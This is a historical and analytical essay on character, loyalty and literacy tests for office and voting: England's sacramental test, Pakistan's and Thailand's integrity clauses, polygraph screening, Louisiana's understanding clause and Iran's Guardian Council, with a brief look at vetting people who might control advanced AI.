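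Ellsworth and Bourne were arguing a case, and nobody counted how many dishonest people took the sacrament, but there is better evidence that the test penalized honesty. In the 1740s the City of London began fining people who refused to serve as sheriff. Sheriffs had to pass the sacramental test, so a strict Dissenter chosen for the post had to violate his conscience or pay £400 or more. History Today's *The Mansion House 'Racket'* reports that fines for refusing the office covered much of the £75,000 cost of the Mansion House, the Lord Mayor's new residence, and that many of those who paid were Dissenters. The scheme made money only because the City could rely on these men not to fake their religion, so a test meant to identify untrustworthy people was instead being used to find and fine people with strong principles. The House of Lords ended the practice in 1767, after a twenty-five-year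 legal battle.

### How many Dissenters held office

Many Dissenters took office without qualifying and hoped that nobody would prosecute them, which they called taking "office with hazard". *A Free and Protestant People* reports that most Dissenting officeholders preferred this to occasional conformity. The risk later fell. From 1718 a prosecution under the Corporation Act had to begin within six months, and from 1726 Parliament passed an Indemnity Act almost every year, giving officeholders who had missed the sacrament more time to take it.

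Historians have disagreed about whom the Indemnity Acts were for. Short noted in *The English Indemnity Acts 1726–1867* that most scholars thought they were meant to relieve Dissenters. The Oxford thesis concludes that Parliament designed them for careless Anglicans but understood how they helped Dissenters. The wording of the Acts supports the thesis, because they excused people who had failed to qualify through ignorance, absence or unavoidable accident, and none of these covered a man who refused on principle.

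The historians David Wykes and James Bradley, whose research the thesis summarises, found that Dissenters held office widely throughout the eighteenth century and effectively dominated some corporations, including Nottingham's. Wykes and Bradley attribute the exclusion of Dissenters elsewhere mostly to the Dissenters' local social standing and to hostile local elites. According to Gaunt's *Peel's Other Repeal*, London had three Dissenting lord mayors in the decade before repeal.

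This does not prove that the Acts had become harmless, because lists of officeholders leave out anyone who never applied. The London Record Society's *Committees for Repeal of the Test and Corporation Acts* (1978) calls it extremely difficult to estimate how many people the laws kept out. Robert Peel, the home secretary, who had opposed repeal, conceded in a February 1828 debate reported by Hansard that some corporations enforced the test and others ignored it, but that fear of the penalty also stopped many Dissenters from seeking office. Opponents were still bringing challenges under the Acts in 1824.

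William Smith was among those who stayed out. He was a Dissenter, but he had long been a member of parliament because the sacramental test did not apply to seats in the Commons. In 1827 he said that he could not hold even the most insignificant Crown office without violating his conscience. He called the annual indemnity a "stalking horse" that had kept the Acts in force for a century, because without it Parliament would have had to repeal them long before (Hansard). This is plausible, since a test that shuts out a large and respectable group every year creates pressure for reform, and lax enforcement relieves that pressure while leaving the law for anyone with a grudge to use.

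### Why people defended the Acts

The defenders' best argument was that the danger had once been real. Lord John Russell, who led the campaign for repeal in the Commons, accepted that Parliament had passed the Acts when some men wanted to destroy the constitution. William Paley, an Anglican philosopher who supported full toleration, thought that a state could justify religious tests when rival sects were competing to become the established church or when a sect preached sedition. Neither condition held for the Dissenters of the 1780s, so he thought they should have full civil rights.

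William Blackstone, the most influential legal writer of the eighteenth century, argued that public office was a favour, not a right, so the state was free to appoint only members of its church if that protected the church better. Defenders of strict vetting still use a version of this argument. It has some force, since refusing someone a post is much less harsh than punishing them, but it leaves open whether the test picks the right people.

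Bishop Sherlock came closest to answering that objection. In 1718 he argued that the real qualification for office was attachment to the established church, and that taking communion was only evidence of it. His argument clearly describes how any values test works, and it also shows where the sacramental test was weak. Communion had been fairly good evidence of attachment while people took it for religious reasons, but once a salary depended on it, they had another reason to take it. Peel's former tutor offered him Sherlock's distinction in 1828, and Peel thought it "too refined" for the House of Commons.

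By then most defenders relied on the Acts' symbolic value and on keeping the peace. The Duke of Wellington, the prime minister, wanted them in reserve in case officeholders attempted "mischief". Peel argued that Dissenters had no practical grievance and that it was wiser not to disturb a quiet arrangement. Russell's reply came close to checking the test's accuracy. Dissenters had in practice held office for most of the previous fifty years, and he asked whether they had tried to overthrow the Church or the law in that time. They had not, which meant that the test had been flagging people who were no threat and that its basic assumption was wrong whether or not anyone cheated.

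### Pakistan's "honest and trustworthy" legislators

The sacramental test was precise, so people could satisfy it without having the loyalty it was meant to show. A legislature can avoid this problem by requiring the virtue itself by law, but judges then have to decide what counts as evidence of it, and nearly anything might qualify.

Pakistan's constitution requires members of parliament to be "sagacious, righteous and non-profligate, honest and ameen" (trustworthy). General Zia-ul-Haq, the military ruler, added this requirement to Article 62 in 1985. He had promised elections within ninety days when he seized power in 1977, but did not hold them until 1985. In 2010 an elected parliament rewrote much of the constitution but kept the clause, adding only that a candidate counts as honest unless a court has declared otherwise.

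The Supreme Court used the clause to remove Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in 2017. The Panama Papers, a leak of documents from an offshore law firm, had linked his children to companies that owned expensive flats in London, and the court ordered an investigation. On 28 July, all five judges on the bench disqualified him over a much smaller matter. Sharif had been chairman of his son's company in Dubai, with a salary on paper of 10,000 dirhams a month that he said he had never drawn. The court held that the unpaid salary was still an asset, that he should have listed it when he stood for election in 2013, and that his sworn declaration was therefore false. The allegations about the flats went to a separate trial.

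The judges were reasonably concerned about disclosure, because voters need to know what politicians own and a disclosure rule is worthless if candidates can leave things out. But such a rule concerns conduct, and a state can enforce it with a fine or a fresh election. The court treated a breach as proof of bad character, although accountants might honestly disagree about whether an uncollected salary belongs on the form. Critics also objected that Sharif could not appeal, because the case had started in the highest court. He could only ask that court to review its decision, and it refused.

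In June 2018 the Supreme Court restored the eligibility of Khawaja Asif, a minister from Sharif's party who had also left details of Gulf employment off his papers. It reasoned that omitting an asset is not dishonest unless the politician acquired or kept it improperly. The two cases differ in some ways, but a politician filling in the form could hardly have predicted both results from the word "honest".

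The judges also disagreed about how long disqualification under the clause lasted. In April 2018 a five-judge bench held that it was permanent, because the constitution set no time limit and the ban therefore lasted as long as the court's declaration did. Parliament passed a five-year limit in 2023. In January 2024 a seven-judge bench overruled the 2018 decision by six votes to one. The majority said that the court had read a lifetime ban into a text that did not contain one, and had restricted the right to stand for election by doing so. It also noted that no law specified which court could declare a person dishonest or what procedure it should follow. The dissenting judge, Yahya Afridi, thought the 2018 decision was right.

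Sharif had by then won his appeals against the corruption convictions that followed his removal, and he returned to parliament in February 2024. The words "honest and ameen" remained in the constitution after the ruling. Another large set of constitutional amendments, in November 2025, also kept them but moved constitutional disputes to a new court. The five-year limit reduces the harm from a mistaken finding but does not make the finding more reliable.

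### Thailand's ethical standards for ministers

Thailand has a newer clause, under which the Constitutional Court removed two prime ministers in just over a year. The 2017 constitution, drafted under a military government, requires ministers to be of "evident integrity" and not to have seriously breached ethical standards. The court writes those standards jointly with several independent agencies, so it helps set the test it later applies.

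On 14 August 2024 the court removed Srettha Thavisin by five votes to four. He had appointed a minister, Pichit Chuenban, who had served six months in prison for contempt of court after apparently trying to bribe court officials with a bag of cash in 2008. Pichit had already resigned to protect the government. Srettha said he had acted in good faith, and his office had taken legal advice on Pichit's eligibility. The majority replied that the advice covered only the specific rules on criminal records and other disqualifications, not integrity. It held that a prime minister who knew about Pichit's past and appointed him anyway lacked integrity himself.

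Paetongtarn Shinawatra succeeded Srettha and served for about a year. In June 2025, during a border dispute, she phoned Hun Sen, Cambodia's former leader and an old friend of her family. She called him "uncle", offered to arrange what he wanted and described a Thai army commander as on the opposing side. Hun Sen released the recording. On 29 August the court removed her by six votes to three, finding that she had put a personal relationship above the national interest and damaged the dignity of her office. She said she had been trying to prevent bloodshed and had sought nothing for herself.

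Both prime ministers had shown poor judgement, and many Thais were angry about the phone call. A parliament could have dismissed either of them for that. The court instead had to find a serious ethical failing, and it inferred one from a single appointment in the first case and a single conversation in the second. Paetongtarn explained that she was negotiating and flattering a difficult neighbour, and her tone fits that explanation about as well as it fits the court's. When an act could have come from good or bad motives, the judge's prior opinion of the person is likely to decide the case. Critics suspect this happened here, because all five prime ministers the court has removed since 2008 came from the political camp of Paetongtarn's father, Thaksin. The votes were close, so the judges did not simply act as a bloc, but a standard that gives judges little guidance would also tend to produce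 close votes.

Thai voters supported writing a new constitution in a referendum held with the February 2026 general election. The ethics clause stays in force until a new text replaces it.

### What coaching does to a character test

A character test for people who might control advanced AI could avoid some of these problems. Psychologists could design it, give it to every candidate in the same way and measure how often it is wrong. But as with malevolence screening, if dangerous people were rare, most of the people it flagged would be harmless, and coaching would make its results less accurate.

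Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It flags 8 dangerous people and about 50 harmless ones. Now suppose that the dangerous candidates hire coaches who teach them what the examiners look for, and the test catches only 40% of them, or 4 of the 10.

| | Without coaching | With coaching |
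|---|---|---|
| Dangerous candidates flagged | 8 | 4 |
| Harmless candidates flagged | about 50 | about 50 |
| Share of flagged candidates who are dangerous | about 14% | about 7% |
| Dangerous candidates who pass | 2 | 6 |
| Share of passing candidates who are dangerous | about 0.2% | about 0.6% |

The false refusals stay the same, because harmless candidates have less reason to pay for coaching. The false passes triple to six, and all six people now hold a certificate of good character. The test still has some value, since 0.6% is better than the 1% expected from picking candidates at random. It does harm overall if an employer or a government trusts the certificate enough to relax its other checks.

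Real screening can do much worse. The US National Research Council studied the use of the polygraph, or lie detector, to find spies among government staff. According to CBS News, the Council estimated that if 10 of 10,000 workers were spies, a polygraph set to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. The Council's report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), explains that the errors depend on the test's accuracy, how rare spies are and where the examiner sets the pass mark. A stricter pass mark catches more spies but also fails more innocent people.

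The polygraph did better when investigators asked about a specific event, such as a known crime. According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), it could then tell lies from truth at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly. A screening examiner doesn't know what a spy may be planning, so they have to ask general questions, which can also make an innocent person nervous about some minor lapse. The polygraph is therefore better for checking what someone did than for judging what sort of person they are.

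Ellsworth's complaint can be put in the same terms. Let *d* be the share of dangerous candidates who fail and *f* the share of harmless candidates who fail. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a person is dangerous by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). In the example, this multiplier is about 0.2 without coaching and 0.6 with it. If *d* falls below *f*, the multiplier rises above one, and those who pass are more likely to be dangerous than those who applied. This can easily happen with an oath, because some honest people refuse it and hardly any liars do.

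An examiner would struggle to notice when this had happened. Checking *d* requires knowing which candidates were dangerous, and those who fooled the test look like everyone else until they misuse their power. A bank that screens thousands of cashiers can eventually compare their test results with records of who stole. Only a handful of people will ever be candidates to control the most advanced AI, which is too few for such a comparison, and wrongly passing even one of them might do irreversible harm.

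## How examiners' discretion and exemptions turned literacy tests into racial exclusion

The clergy and courts that ran England's sacramental test had little discretion, because they only had to establish whether a man had taken communion. Voter registrars in Louisiana and much of the rest of the American South had far more. The laws they applied rarely mentioned race, yet helped keep most Black southerners from voting for decades.

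The term "literacy test" is often used for three different rules. A plain literacy test checks whether an applicant can read or write. An understanding clause makes the applicant explain a passage of law to an official's satisfaction. A grandfather clause excuses people from a test if they or their ancestors could vote before a certain date.

### An applicant in Webster Parish

Edward Morgan, a Black resident of Webster Parish in north-western Louisiana, had been a registered voter since 1945. A new registration period began in January 1961, and he went to register again on January 2. He described the visit to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (1961), a federal fact-finding body that held hearings in New Orleans.

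The registrar, Winnice Clement, handed Morgan a page of the state constitution about the legislature's power to tax. She had chosen the passage and was the only judge of his answer. He read it and had barely begun to explain it when she told him he was wrong. He tried twice more, with the same result.

Clement gave the application form only to people who had already satisfied her on the constitution. Morgan never filled one in, so there was no record of his visit or of her reason for refusing him. She had once given out the form first, and told the Commission she changed because she "just didn't want to keep all the cards". She heard Morgan testify and said she didn't remember the incident. Morgan had helped other Black residents try to register, and had explained their difficulty at an earlier hearing: "Nobody knows whether it is going to be satisfactory to her."

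Some applicants never learned that they had failed, or why. Hester Williams, a mother of seven in Bossier Parish, made five round trips of 70 miles to the registrar's office. Each time she filled in the form, the registrar took it without comment, and she heard nothing more. Eugene Williams, a farmer in the same parish, made seven attempts. On the last, the registrar told him his form was all right. When he phoned later, she said it wasn't, and she never told him why. State law allowed refused applicants to appeal, but that was little use to people who didn't know they had been refused or didn't know why.

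Many applicants failed before they reached the constitution. John Henry Scott, the pastor of a church his great-grandfather had founded in East Carroll Parish, tried to register seven times. Each time he needed two registered voters from his precinct to identify him, but all the registered voters were white and none would do it. The form also asked for the applicant's age in years, months and days. When the Commission asked the registrar of Plaquemines Parish to demonstrate the calculation, she got her own age wrong by almost a month. A sample form and instructions from New Orleans, in *Louisiana voter application and literacy test* (1963), describe five versions with the same questions in different orders. Applicants had to strike out "have" or "have not" in a series of questions about their morals, and the two could appear in either order.

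Poor records also made disputes hard to settle. Jewell Wade, a young veteran, said the registrar of Jackson Parish rejected him for underlining "Mr." when he should have circled it. The registrar said he had misspelled "October" and "Democratic". The Commission gave her the chance to produce his card, but she declined.

### How the same answer could pass or fail

Plaquemines Parish's procedure looked much fairer. The registrar fanned out 25 cards, each with three passages from the state or federal constitution, and the applicant chose one without seeing what was on it. The applicant then explained each passage in writing and had to get two of the three right. The registrar marked the answers against an official key.

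The Commission's staff examined 2,384 cards that registered voters had completed. Two of the 25 versions of the card accounted for 86% of them, all from white voters. A random draw would have produced those two versions about 8% of the time. Both versions included easy passages, on freedom of speech and religion. Of 52 Black applicants whom the registrar rejected, only two had drawn either version.

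The draw was almost certainly rigged. The written answers let investigators discover this, which would have been much harder with Clement's oral test. Leander Perez, the former district attorney who had written the official answers, suggested instead that successful applicants told the next person in line which number to pick. But a Black applicant testified that the numbers were only on the front of the cards, where applicants couldn't see them when choosing, and the registrar had said that applicants didn't know which card they were selecting.

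Judge Wisdom, who wrote the 1963 ruling against Louisiana's test, found that registrars elsewhere showed white applicants sample answers. One applicant signed the sample card by mistake. In one parish, when the registrar changed the wording of her sample answer, the wording of nearly every applicant's answer changed too.

Black applicants got no such help, and registrars often rejected their good answers. One applicant explained that officials can't enter a person's house and take things without a warrant specifying what they are looking for. The registrar rejected this answer, though it is a decent summary of the Fourth Amendment. Henry Kimp, a former serviceman, defined treason as aiding the enemy in wartime with information about the United States, which roughly matches part of the constitutional definition. The registrar told him he didn't understand what he had read. Another applicant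 recalled a registrar saying that the answer was right, "but it wasn't like she wanted me to say it".

### The grandfather clause and the understanding clause

In 1888, Louisiana's voter rolls listed 127,923 Black and 126,884 white voters. Black votes helped decide the elections for governor in 1892 and 1896, and white politicians feared that any split among white voters would give Black voters the balance of power. The state called a constitutional convention, which met in February 1898.

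Under the new constitution, a man could qualify to vote by filling in the application without help, to show that he could read and write, or by owning property assessed at $300 and having paid the taxes on it. Thomas Kernan, a lawyer and delegate, wrote that these rules alone would exclude between 20,000 and 40,000 white voters. He said the convention was unwilling to exclude that many white voters, even to exclude more than 100,000 Black voters.

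The delegates therefore added an exemption for any man "entitled to vote" on or before 1 January 1867, and for his sons and grandsons. Louisiana's constitution first gave Black men the vote in 1868, so the cutoff exempted illiterate white men but almost no one else who had failed the other tests. Medina points out in *The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* that the constitution's restrictions on voting were race-neutral on their face.

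The convention's president, Ernest Kruttschnitt, justified the new rules by the need to remove "the mass of corrupt and illiterate voters" who had degraded the state's politics. This was a respectable argument, since politicians had been buying votes and a man who can't read a ballot is easier to cheat. But it couldn't justify exempting illiterate people because of who their grandfathers were. Near the end of the convention, Kruttschnitt was franker, asking whether the plan didn't let the white man vote and stop the Black man, "and isn't that what we came here for?" Thomas Semmes, who chaired the judiciary committee, said the delegates had met "to establish the supremacy of the white race".

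The delegates could have used an understanding clause instead, as Mississippi had done in 1890. Under such a clause, an official can read a passage aloud to an illiterate white man, accept whatever he says about it and register him. This allows the same exemption as Louisiana's grandfather clause, but at the official's discretion. Many delegates disliked this. Kernan objected that there would be as many different tests as there were articles in the constitution, and that an official could admit or exclude voters "at his own sweet will and pleasure". According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the governor called the grandfather clause the more "upright and manly" method.

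Anyone can read an exemption written into a law and work out whom it helps, which makes it easier to challenge. In 1915 the Supreme Court struck down a similar clause in Oklahoma. Louisiana needed a replacement, and in 1921 it held another convention. The chairman of the suffrage committee, former governor Ruffin Pleasant, proposed reserving the vote for peoples who had lived north of the twentieth parallel before Columbus reached America. The committee rejected this. It met in secret and kept no minutes because, as Pleasant explained, a subject might come up "which we would not care to have preserved". It settled on the understanding clause that the earlier delegates had found too dishonest.

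### Registration before and after 1898

Wisdom compared the rolls at the start of 1897 with those of March 1900 and attributed the collapse in Black registration to the new constitution. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights also gives a count from 1 January 1898, which complicates that explanation.

| Date | White voters | Black voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1897 | 164,088 | 130,344 |
| 1 January 1898 | 74,133 | 12,902 |
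| 17 March 1900 | 125,437 | 5,320 |

Black registration fell by 96% over the whole period, but about nine-tenths of that fall came before the convention met. White registration also dropped by more than half in 1897. The state had begun to enforce stricter registration rules that year, and some people may not have registered again by the middle count.

After the convention, more than 50,000 white voters joined the rolls, while Black registration again fell by more than half. The constitution's main effect may therefore have been to let white voters return and stop Black voters from returning. By 1910, only 730 Black men were registered statewide.

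Even with the exemption, white registration was about a quarter lower in 1900 than in 1897 by these counts. Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century*, a partisan site's summary of academic research, puts the fall at 40% over two years and says that many poor white men never claimed the exemption.

### How Louisiana revived its test

Registrars hardly used the understanding clause for its first thirty years. They didn't need it, because the Democratic Party let only white people vote in its primaries and the Democratic candidate nearly always won the general election. After the Supreme Court ended white primaries in 1944, Black registration rose from about 1,000 to 161,410 by 1956, or 15% of the state's voters.

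In 1954, soon after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, Louisiana's legislature set up a committee to preserve segregation. Its chairman, state senator William Rainach, also led the Association of Citizens' Councils, a private network of segregationist groups. Rainach and the committee's lawyer, William Shaw, wrote a manual on voter registration, which they called "The Key to Victory in the Segregation Struggle". The state distributed it to registrars and required them to attend meetings about it.

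Shaw told the registrars that explaining the constitution was a test of "native intelligence", which he said most white people had and most Black people lacked. Mary Flournoy, a former registrar, testified that Rainach told her to use "those hard cards" on Black applicants. The official justification was no more convincing than it had been in 1898, because Louisiana let illiterate people vote until 1960 and still had 37,365 of them on its rolls in November 1962.

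The campaign also created a new, unwritten exemption from the understanding test for most white voters. Members of the Citizens' Councils searched the rolls for mistakes and challenged the registrations of Black voters, but not those of white voters with the same mistakes. In Washington Parish, they removed 85% of the Black voters and 0.07% of the white ones. Voters who were removed had to apply again, which in many parishes meant passing the test. Most white voters had registered before the test came into use and never had to take it. Like the grandfather clause, this excused people because of when they had qualified.

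In 1962 Louisiana introduced a multiple-choice citizenship examination with fixed answers, but again only new applicants would have to take it. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in 1965 that the 21 parishes known to have used the understanding test should generally not use the new examination until they had re-registered all voters, so that it would "apply alike to all or to none". A hard test that exempts existing members can be as unfair as a corrupt one if those members were selected corruptly.

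Louisiana also tested character, and in 1960 it defined "good character" partly by specific acts. Voters approved an amendment that disqualified people for certain criminal convictions, for living in a common-law marriage or for having a child outside marriage. The legislature also widened the crime of disturbing the peace to cover people who refused to leave a shop or lunch counter when told to, as civil rights protesters were then doing. A conviction could be enough to disqualify a protester from voting. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights concluded that the new crimes targeted Black residents. A court could check whether someone had broken these rules, but the legislature had chosen conduct that would exclude its opponents.

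### Measuring the effect of the understanding clause

In the 21 parishes, Black registration fell from 25,361 in 1956 to 10,351 in August 1962, while white registration hardly changed. Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, tried to estimate how much the understanding clause contributed to declines like this. They collected Louisiana's registration figures from the end of Reconstruction (the period of federal intervention after the Civil War) to the present, and compared parishes that used the clause with those that did not.

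Black registration rates dropped by nearly 30 percentage points where registrars used the clause, with little effect on white registration (2.5%, according to Democracy Docket). In parishes that did not use the clause, Black registration held fairly steady and tended to rise.

The comparison works if Black registration would otherwise have followed a similar path in both groups of parishes, but there are reasons to doubt this. Parishes that used the clause had larger Black populations, so their white residents had more power to lose and probably fought harder to keep it. Wisdom also found that almost every parish that adopted the test removed Black voters from the rolls or made them register again at about the same time. The 30-point figure may therefore measure the combined effect of the test and the purges.

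The comparison could also underestimate the harm registrars did, because the parishes without the test had other ways to exclude people. In Caddo Parish, where the registrar disapproved of the test and never gave it, Dorothy Jackson tried to prove her identity with her beautician's licences. A clerk told her the licence from 1957 was too old and the one from 1960 wasn't old enough. She came back with the licence from 1959, and the registrar still rejected her.

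After the Voting Rights Act of 1965, Black registration recovered by about the same amount in the parishes that had used the clause, which suggests the test had been a major obstacle. But the Act removed other obstacles too, so we can't isolate the test's effect from the recovery either.

St. Helena Parish illustrates how registration could fall so far. In September 1960, 57% of its Black adults were registered. All registrations expired at the end of the year, and a new registrar began using the understanding test. By May 1961, about 100 Black residents had registered, down from roughly 1,200, and 57 had failed the test. Most of the others who had been registered had not completed an application, perhaps because they expected to fail or feared trouble, so the pass rate doesn't capture most of the decline. White registration also fell, from 2,400 to 1,400, but only about 100 white applicants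 had failed.

### Law, violence and custom

Scholars have disagreed about how much laws like these mattered. The political scientist V. O. Key suggested in 1949 that southern states often wrote into law an exclusion they had already achieved by force, fraud and social pressure. The historian J. Morgan Kousser argued from election returns in 1974 that the laws themselves had sharply reduced voting.

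Louisiana gives some support to both. White militias fought for control of the state in the 1870s and violence marred later elections, but it evidently did not remove Black voters from the rolls, where they still slightly outnumbered white voters in 1888. Being registered did not guarantee that they could vote freely, however. In 1896 the governor campaigned on white supremacy and won his largest majorities in the parishes with the most Black voters, which is hard to explain without fraud, bribery or intimidation.

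In other states, fear alone could be enough to keep Black residents from voting. Nearly two-thirds of the people in McCormick County, South Carolina, were Black, but the first Black voter did not register there until 1959. By the following summer 49 had registered. Some lost their jobs for registering, and only one of the 49 seems to have voted in the June 1960 primary. None voted in November. In Fayette County, Tennessee, about 1,500 Black residents registered after the federal government intervened. White merchants stopped trading with them and banks called in their loans. Tennessee had no literacy test, so the county's white residents had to punish each voter individually and in public, whereas a registrar with an understanding clause could achieve much the same result quietly and at the state's expense.

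Keele and colleagues' estimate suggests that the law made a large difference in Louisiana in the 1950s and 1960s. It doesn't settle the argument about the 1890s, when white southerners used far more violence.

### Were literacy tests fairer in the North?

Northern states had literacy tests too. Connecticut and Massachusetts introduced theirs in the 1850s, when many native-born Protestants wanted to limit the influence of Irish Catholic immigrants. Massachusetts exempted men who could already vote and men over sixty. New York began requiring new voters to read and write English in the 1920s.

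New York's system avoided most of the faults in Louisiana's. State education officials wrote standard papers, applicants gave written answers to questions about a short passage, and people could show a school certificate instead. This left local officials much less room to invent harder questions for applicants they disliked. But even when examiners didn't cheat, the test excluded many citizens because it was in English, including Puerto Ricans who had moved to New York and could read and write well in Spanish.

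North Carolina tested reading and writing and had no understanding clause. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that such a test was constitutional if officials applied it fairly. But the state left the test to precinct registrars, and some added their own questions. Black applicants in Franklin County reported that a registrar asked what "create" meant and whether all people were "born alike". In Hertford County the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found no discrimination or intimidation, yet only 8.8% of Black adults were registered to vote.

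Even a fair reading test would have excluded most Black citizens of Louisiana in 1898, when only a third of them could read. Slavery had ended 33 years earlier, and slaveholders had generally kept the people they enslaved from learning to read. The delegates knew this, and Kernan estimated that no more than about a tenth of Black men of voting age could pass the new test. Much of the harm therefore came from unequal schooling, which a literacy test turns into unequal voting even when everyone follows the rules. Discretion then lets officials exclude people who have managed to get an education anyway.

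### Winnice Clement

Clement, the registrar who refused Edward Morgan, had once been unusually fair. Webster Parish had no Black voters when she took office in 1940. Registrars customarily signed up white applicants without a test if they seemed able to read and write, and she did the same for Black applicants. By 1956 nearly 2,000 Black residents were on the rolls.

The Citizens' Councils were by then active in the parish. According to 64 Parishes, an online encyclopedia of Louisiana, Rainach claimed that they had 8,000 members in thirteen parishes that February. The local council demanded that Clement enforce the law, and the state official who supervised registrars visited her. Clement began enforcing it strictly on everybody on 23 February, and within two weeks 24 white applicants had failed.

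The council kept protesting, and Governor Robert Kennon fired her. His successor, Earl Long, reinstated her in May. She later told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that she was strict in 1957, "right after they did everything but shoot me". She had tried being lenient with everyone and strict with everyone, and neither had satisfied the council, which wanted different results for Black and white applicants.

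The registrar had previously been strict with everyone. In *United States v. Clement*, Dawkins (1964) found after a trial that from January 1957 she gave the oral test only to Black applicants. Those she failed included three school principals, four teachers and a dentist, while white people who had left school after the second grade registered without taking it. Black registration in the parish fell from 1,773 in October 1956 to 130 at the end of 1960, and white registration fell by about 5%.

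Clement told the Commission that she sometimes skipped the test for people she knew, and agreed that she knew more white than Black people. In a segregated town, an exemption for acquaintances would have excluded Black applicants even if she bore them no ill will. But the exemption does not explain all of her behaviour. Two witnesses said that she asked a Black applicant whether he had any illegitimate children and, when he said no, called him a "damned liar". She told the Commission that she might have said it to someone.

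The government had to prove its case with testimony from 31 Black witnesses who had failed the oral test and 27 white witnesses who had never taken it. Shaheen, Marshall and colleagues told the court in *Plaintiff's Proposed Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Decree* that this testimony was the only available record of how the examiner had used the test.

In September 1962 Clement switched to the state's multiple-choice examination. It was harder than anything white applicants had faced, but its answers were either right or wrong, and Black applicants began to pass in large numbers. By the government's account, Black registration doubled in six weeks early in 1963. Clement then brought back the oral test, again only for Black applicants. Of the 178 Black applicants who filled in the application form, she also rejected 24 for small errors or omissions, though all 24 had passed the multiple-choice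 examination. She rejected one of 527 white applicants for that reason.

Clement was responsible for what she did after 1956, but her earlier record makes it hard to blame the exclusion on her character alone. A fixed standard would have helped an honest registrar defend her decisions, because she could have shown critics the marked papers, but it would not have protected her from a governor willing to fire her for marking them fairly. Clement retired in May 1966, after the Voting Rights Act had taken effect in the parish. By July, nearly 1,800 Black residents were on the rolls, about as many as ten years earlier.

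## What happens when those in power appoint the examiners

Winnice Clement lost her job for testing everyone strictly, because the governor could replace her with someone more helpful. Governments can influence national elections in the same way when they appoint the officials who decide who may stand. The winners then appoint the next officials, so a modest bias can grow with each election, even if most of the officials believe they are applying the rules honestly.

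### How a small bias grows

Suppose 100 allies of the government and 100 of its rivals apply to stand for parliament, and the two groups are equally fit for office. The examiners pass 90% of the allies and 60% of the rivals, so allies make up 60% of the candidates. If voters choose among the candidates roughly at random, allies win about 60% of the seats and appoint the next examiners. The new examiners pass 95% of allies and 30% of rivals, so allies now make up 76% of the candidates.

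By then some rivals may decide that applying is a waste of time. If half the rivals don't apply and the pass rates don't change, the allies' share rises to 86%.

| Election | Allies who pass | Rivals who pass | Allies' share of the slate | Share of all applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% | 25% |
| Second | 95 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 76% | 38% |
| Third | 95 of 100 | 15 of 50 | 86% | 27% |

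A low refusal rate is poor evidence that an election is open. The examiners refuse a smaller share of applicants in the third election than in the second, even though the slate is more lopsided. If no rivals applied, they would refuse only 5%.

Real voters don't choose at random. Sixty rivals are enough to threaten a government if the public likes them, and in a presidential election one is enough. A government that wants to be sure of staying in power has to keep out its most popular rivals, which may take only a handful of refusals and barely change the overall pass rates.

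Unequal pass rates don't prove capture either, because the ruler's rivals might really be less fit, for example if their party has just attempted a coup. But a sincere examiner, however harsh, would judge the same behaviour alike in allies and rivals, and would not fail someone who had passed before merely because they had since quarrelled with the ruler. It is also suspicious if the examiners are competing for office themselves, or if the government tightens the test just after losing an election.

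### Iran's Guardian Council

Iran has an elected president and parliament, but a senior cleric, the supreme leader, has authority over both. The Guardian Council decides who may run for president or parliament. The leader appoints six of its twelve members, all clerics, and can dismiss them at will. The head of the judiciary, whom the leader also appoints, nominates the other six, all lawyers, for parliament to confirm.

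Candidates need the Council's approval to stand for either of two bodies that influence its own membership. Parliament confirms the Council's lawyers, and the Assembly of Experts, made up of 88 clerics, chooses the supreme leader and can in theory remove him.

The Council acquired much of this power by interpreting the constitution. The text expressly lets it confirm the suitability of presidential candidates, but for other elections it refers to "supervision". That could mean watching the vote and reporting irregularities, or rejecting candidates only on documented evidence. In 1991 the Council, as the constitution's official interpreter, settled this dispute about its own power by ruling that supervision included a general right to approve or reject candidates.

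The official justification is that voters should not be able to hand an Islamic republic to someone who would dismantle it. Iran's constitution requires a president to be pious, trustworthy and convinced of the republic's fundamental principles. Many democracies apply a milder version of this idea by banning parties that want to abolish the constitution. The Iranian standard depends much more on what candidates believe, and the Council decides what counts as evidence of those beliefs.

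| Election | Applicants | Approved | Prominent people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, 2009 | 476 | 4 | |
| President, 2013 | about 680 | 8 | Former president Rafsanjani |
| President, 2021 | 592 | 7 | Former president Ahmadinejad, former speaker Larijani, first vice-president Jahangiri |
| Parliament, March 2024 | 24,829 | 15,200 | 26 sitting members |
| Assembly of Experts, March 2024 | 510 | 144 | Former president Rouhani |
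| President, June 2024 | 80 | 6 | Ahmadinejad, Larijani and Jahangiri again |

The tiny approval rates for presidential candidates prove little, because hundreds of people with no political experience used to register. The parliamentary figures are just as hard to interpret. The Stimson Center's *Iran's Faustian 2024 Elections* notes that the Council approved more candidates per seat in March 2024 than ever before. But most of them leaned conservative, and official turnout was 41%, the lowest in any parliamentary election since the 1979 revolution.

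Even a comparison of pass rates by faction can miss the problem, which is clearer in the refusals of well-known politicians. *Candidates*, a guide from the United States Institute of Peace, counts 56 principlists (hardline and traditional conservatives) and 15 reformists among the 80 people who registered to run for president in June 2024. The Council approved five principlists (9%) and one reformist (7%). Those rates are nearly equal, and with so few approvals the difference means nothing.

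### People who passed and then failed

Four men served as president of Iran between 1989 and 2021, and the Council later barred three of them from running for office again. In 2013 it rejected Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, one of the founders of the Islamic Republic. Its spokesman had suggested that a person who could work only a few hours a day should not be approved. Rafsanjani was 78, eight years younger than the Council's secretary, Ahmad Jannati, who still held that post in 2026.

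The Council approved Mahmoud Ahmadinejad in 2005 and 2009, and certified his disputed re-election. He then fell out with the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the Council refused him in 2017, 2021 and 2024.

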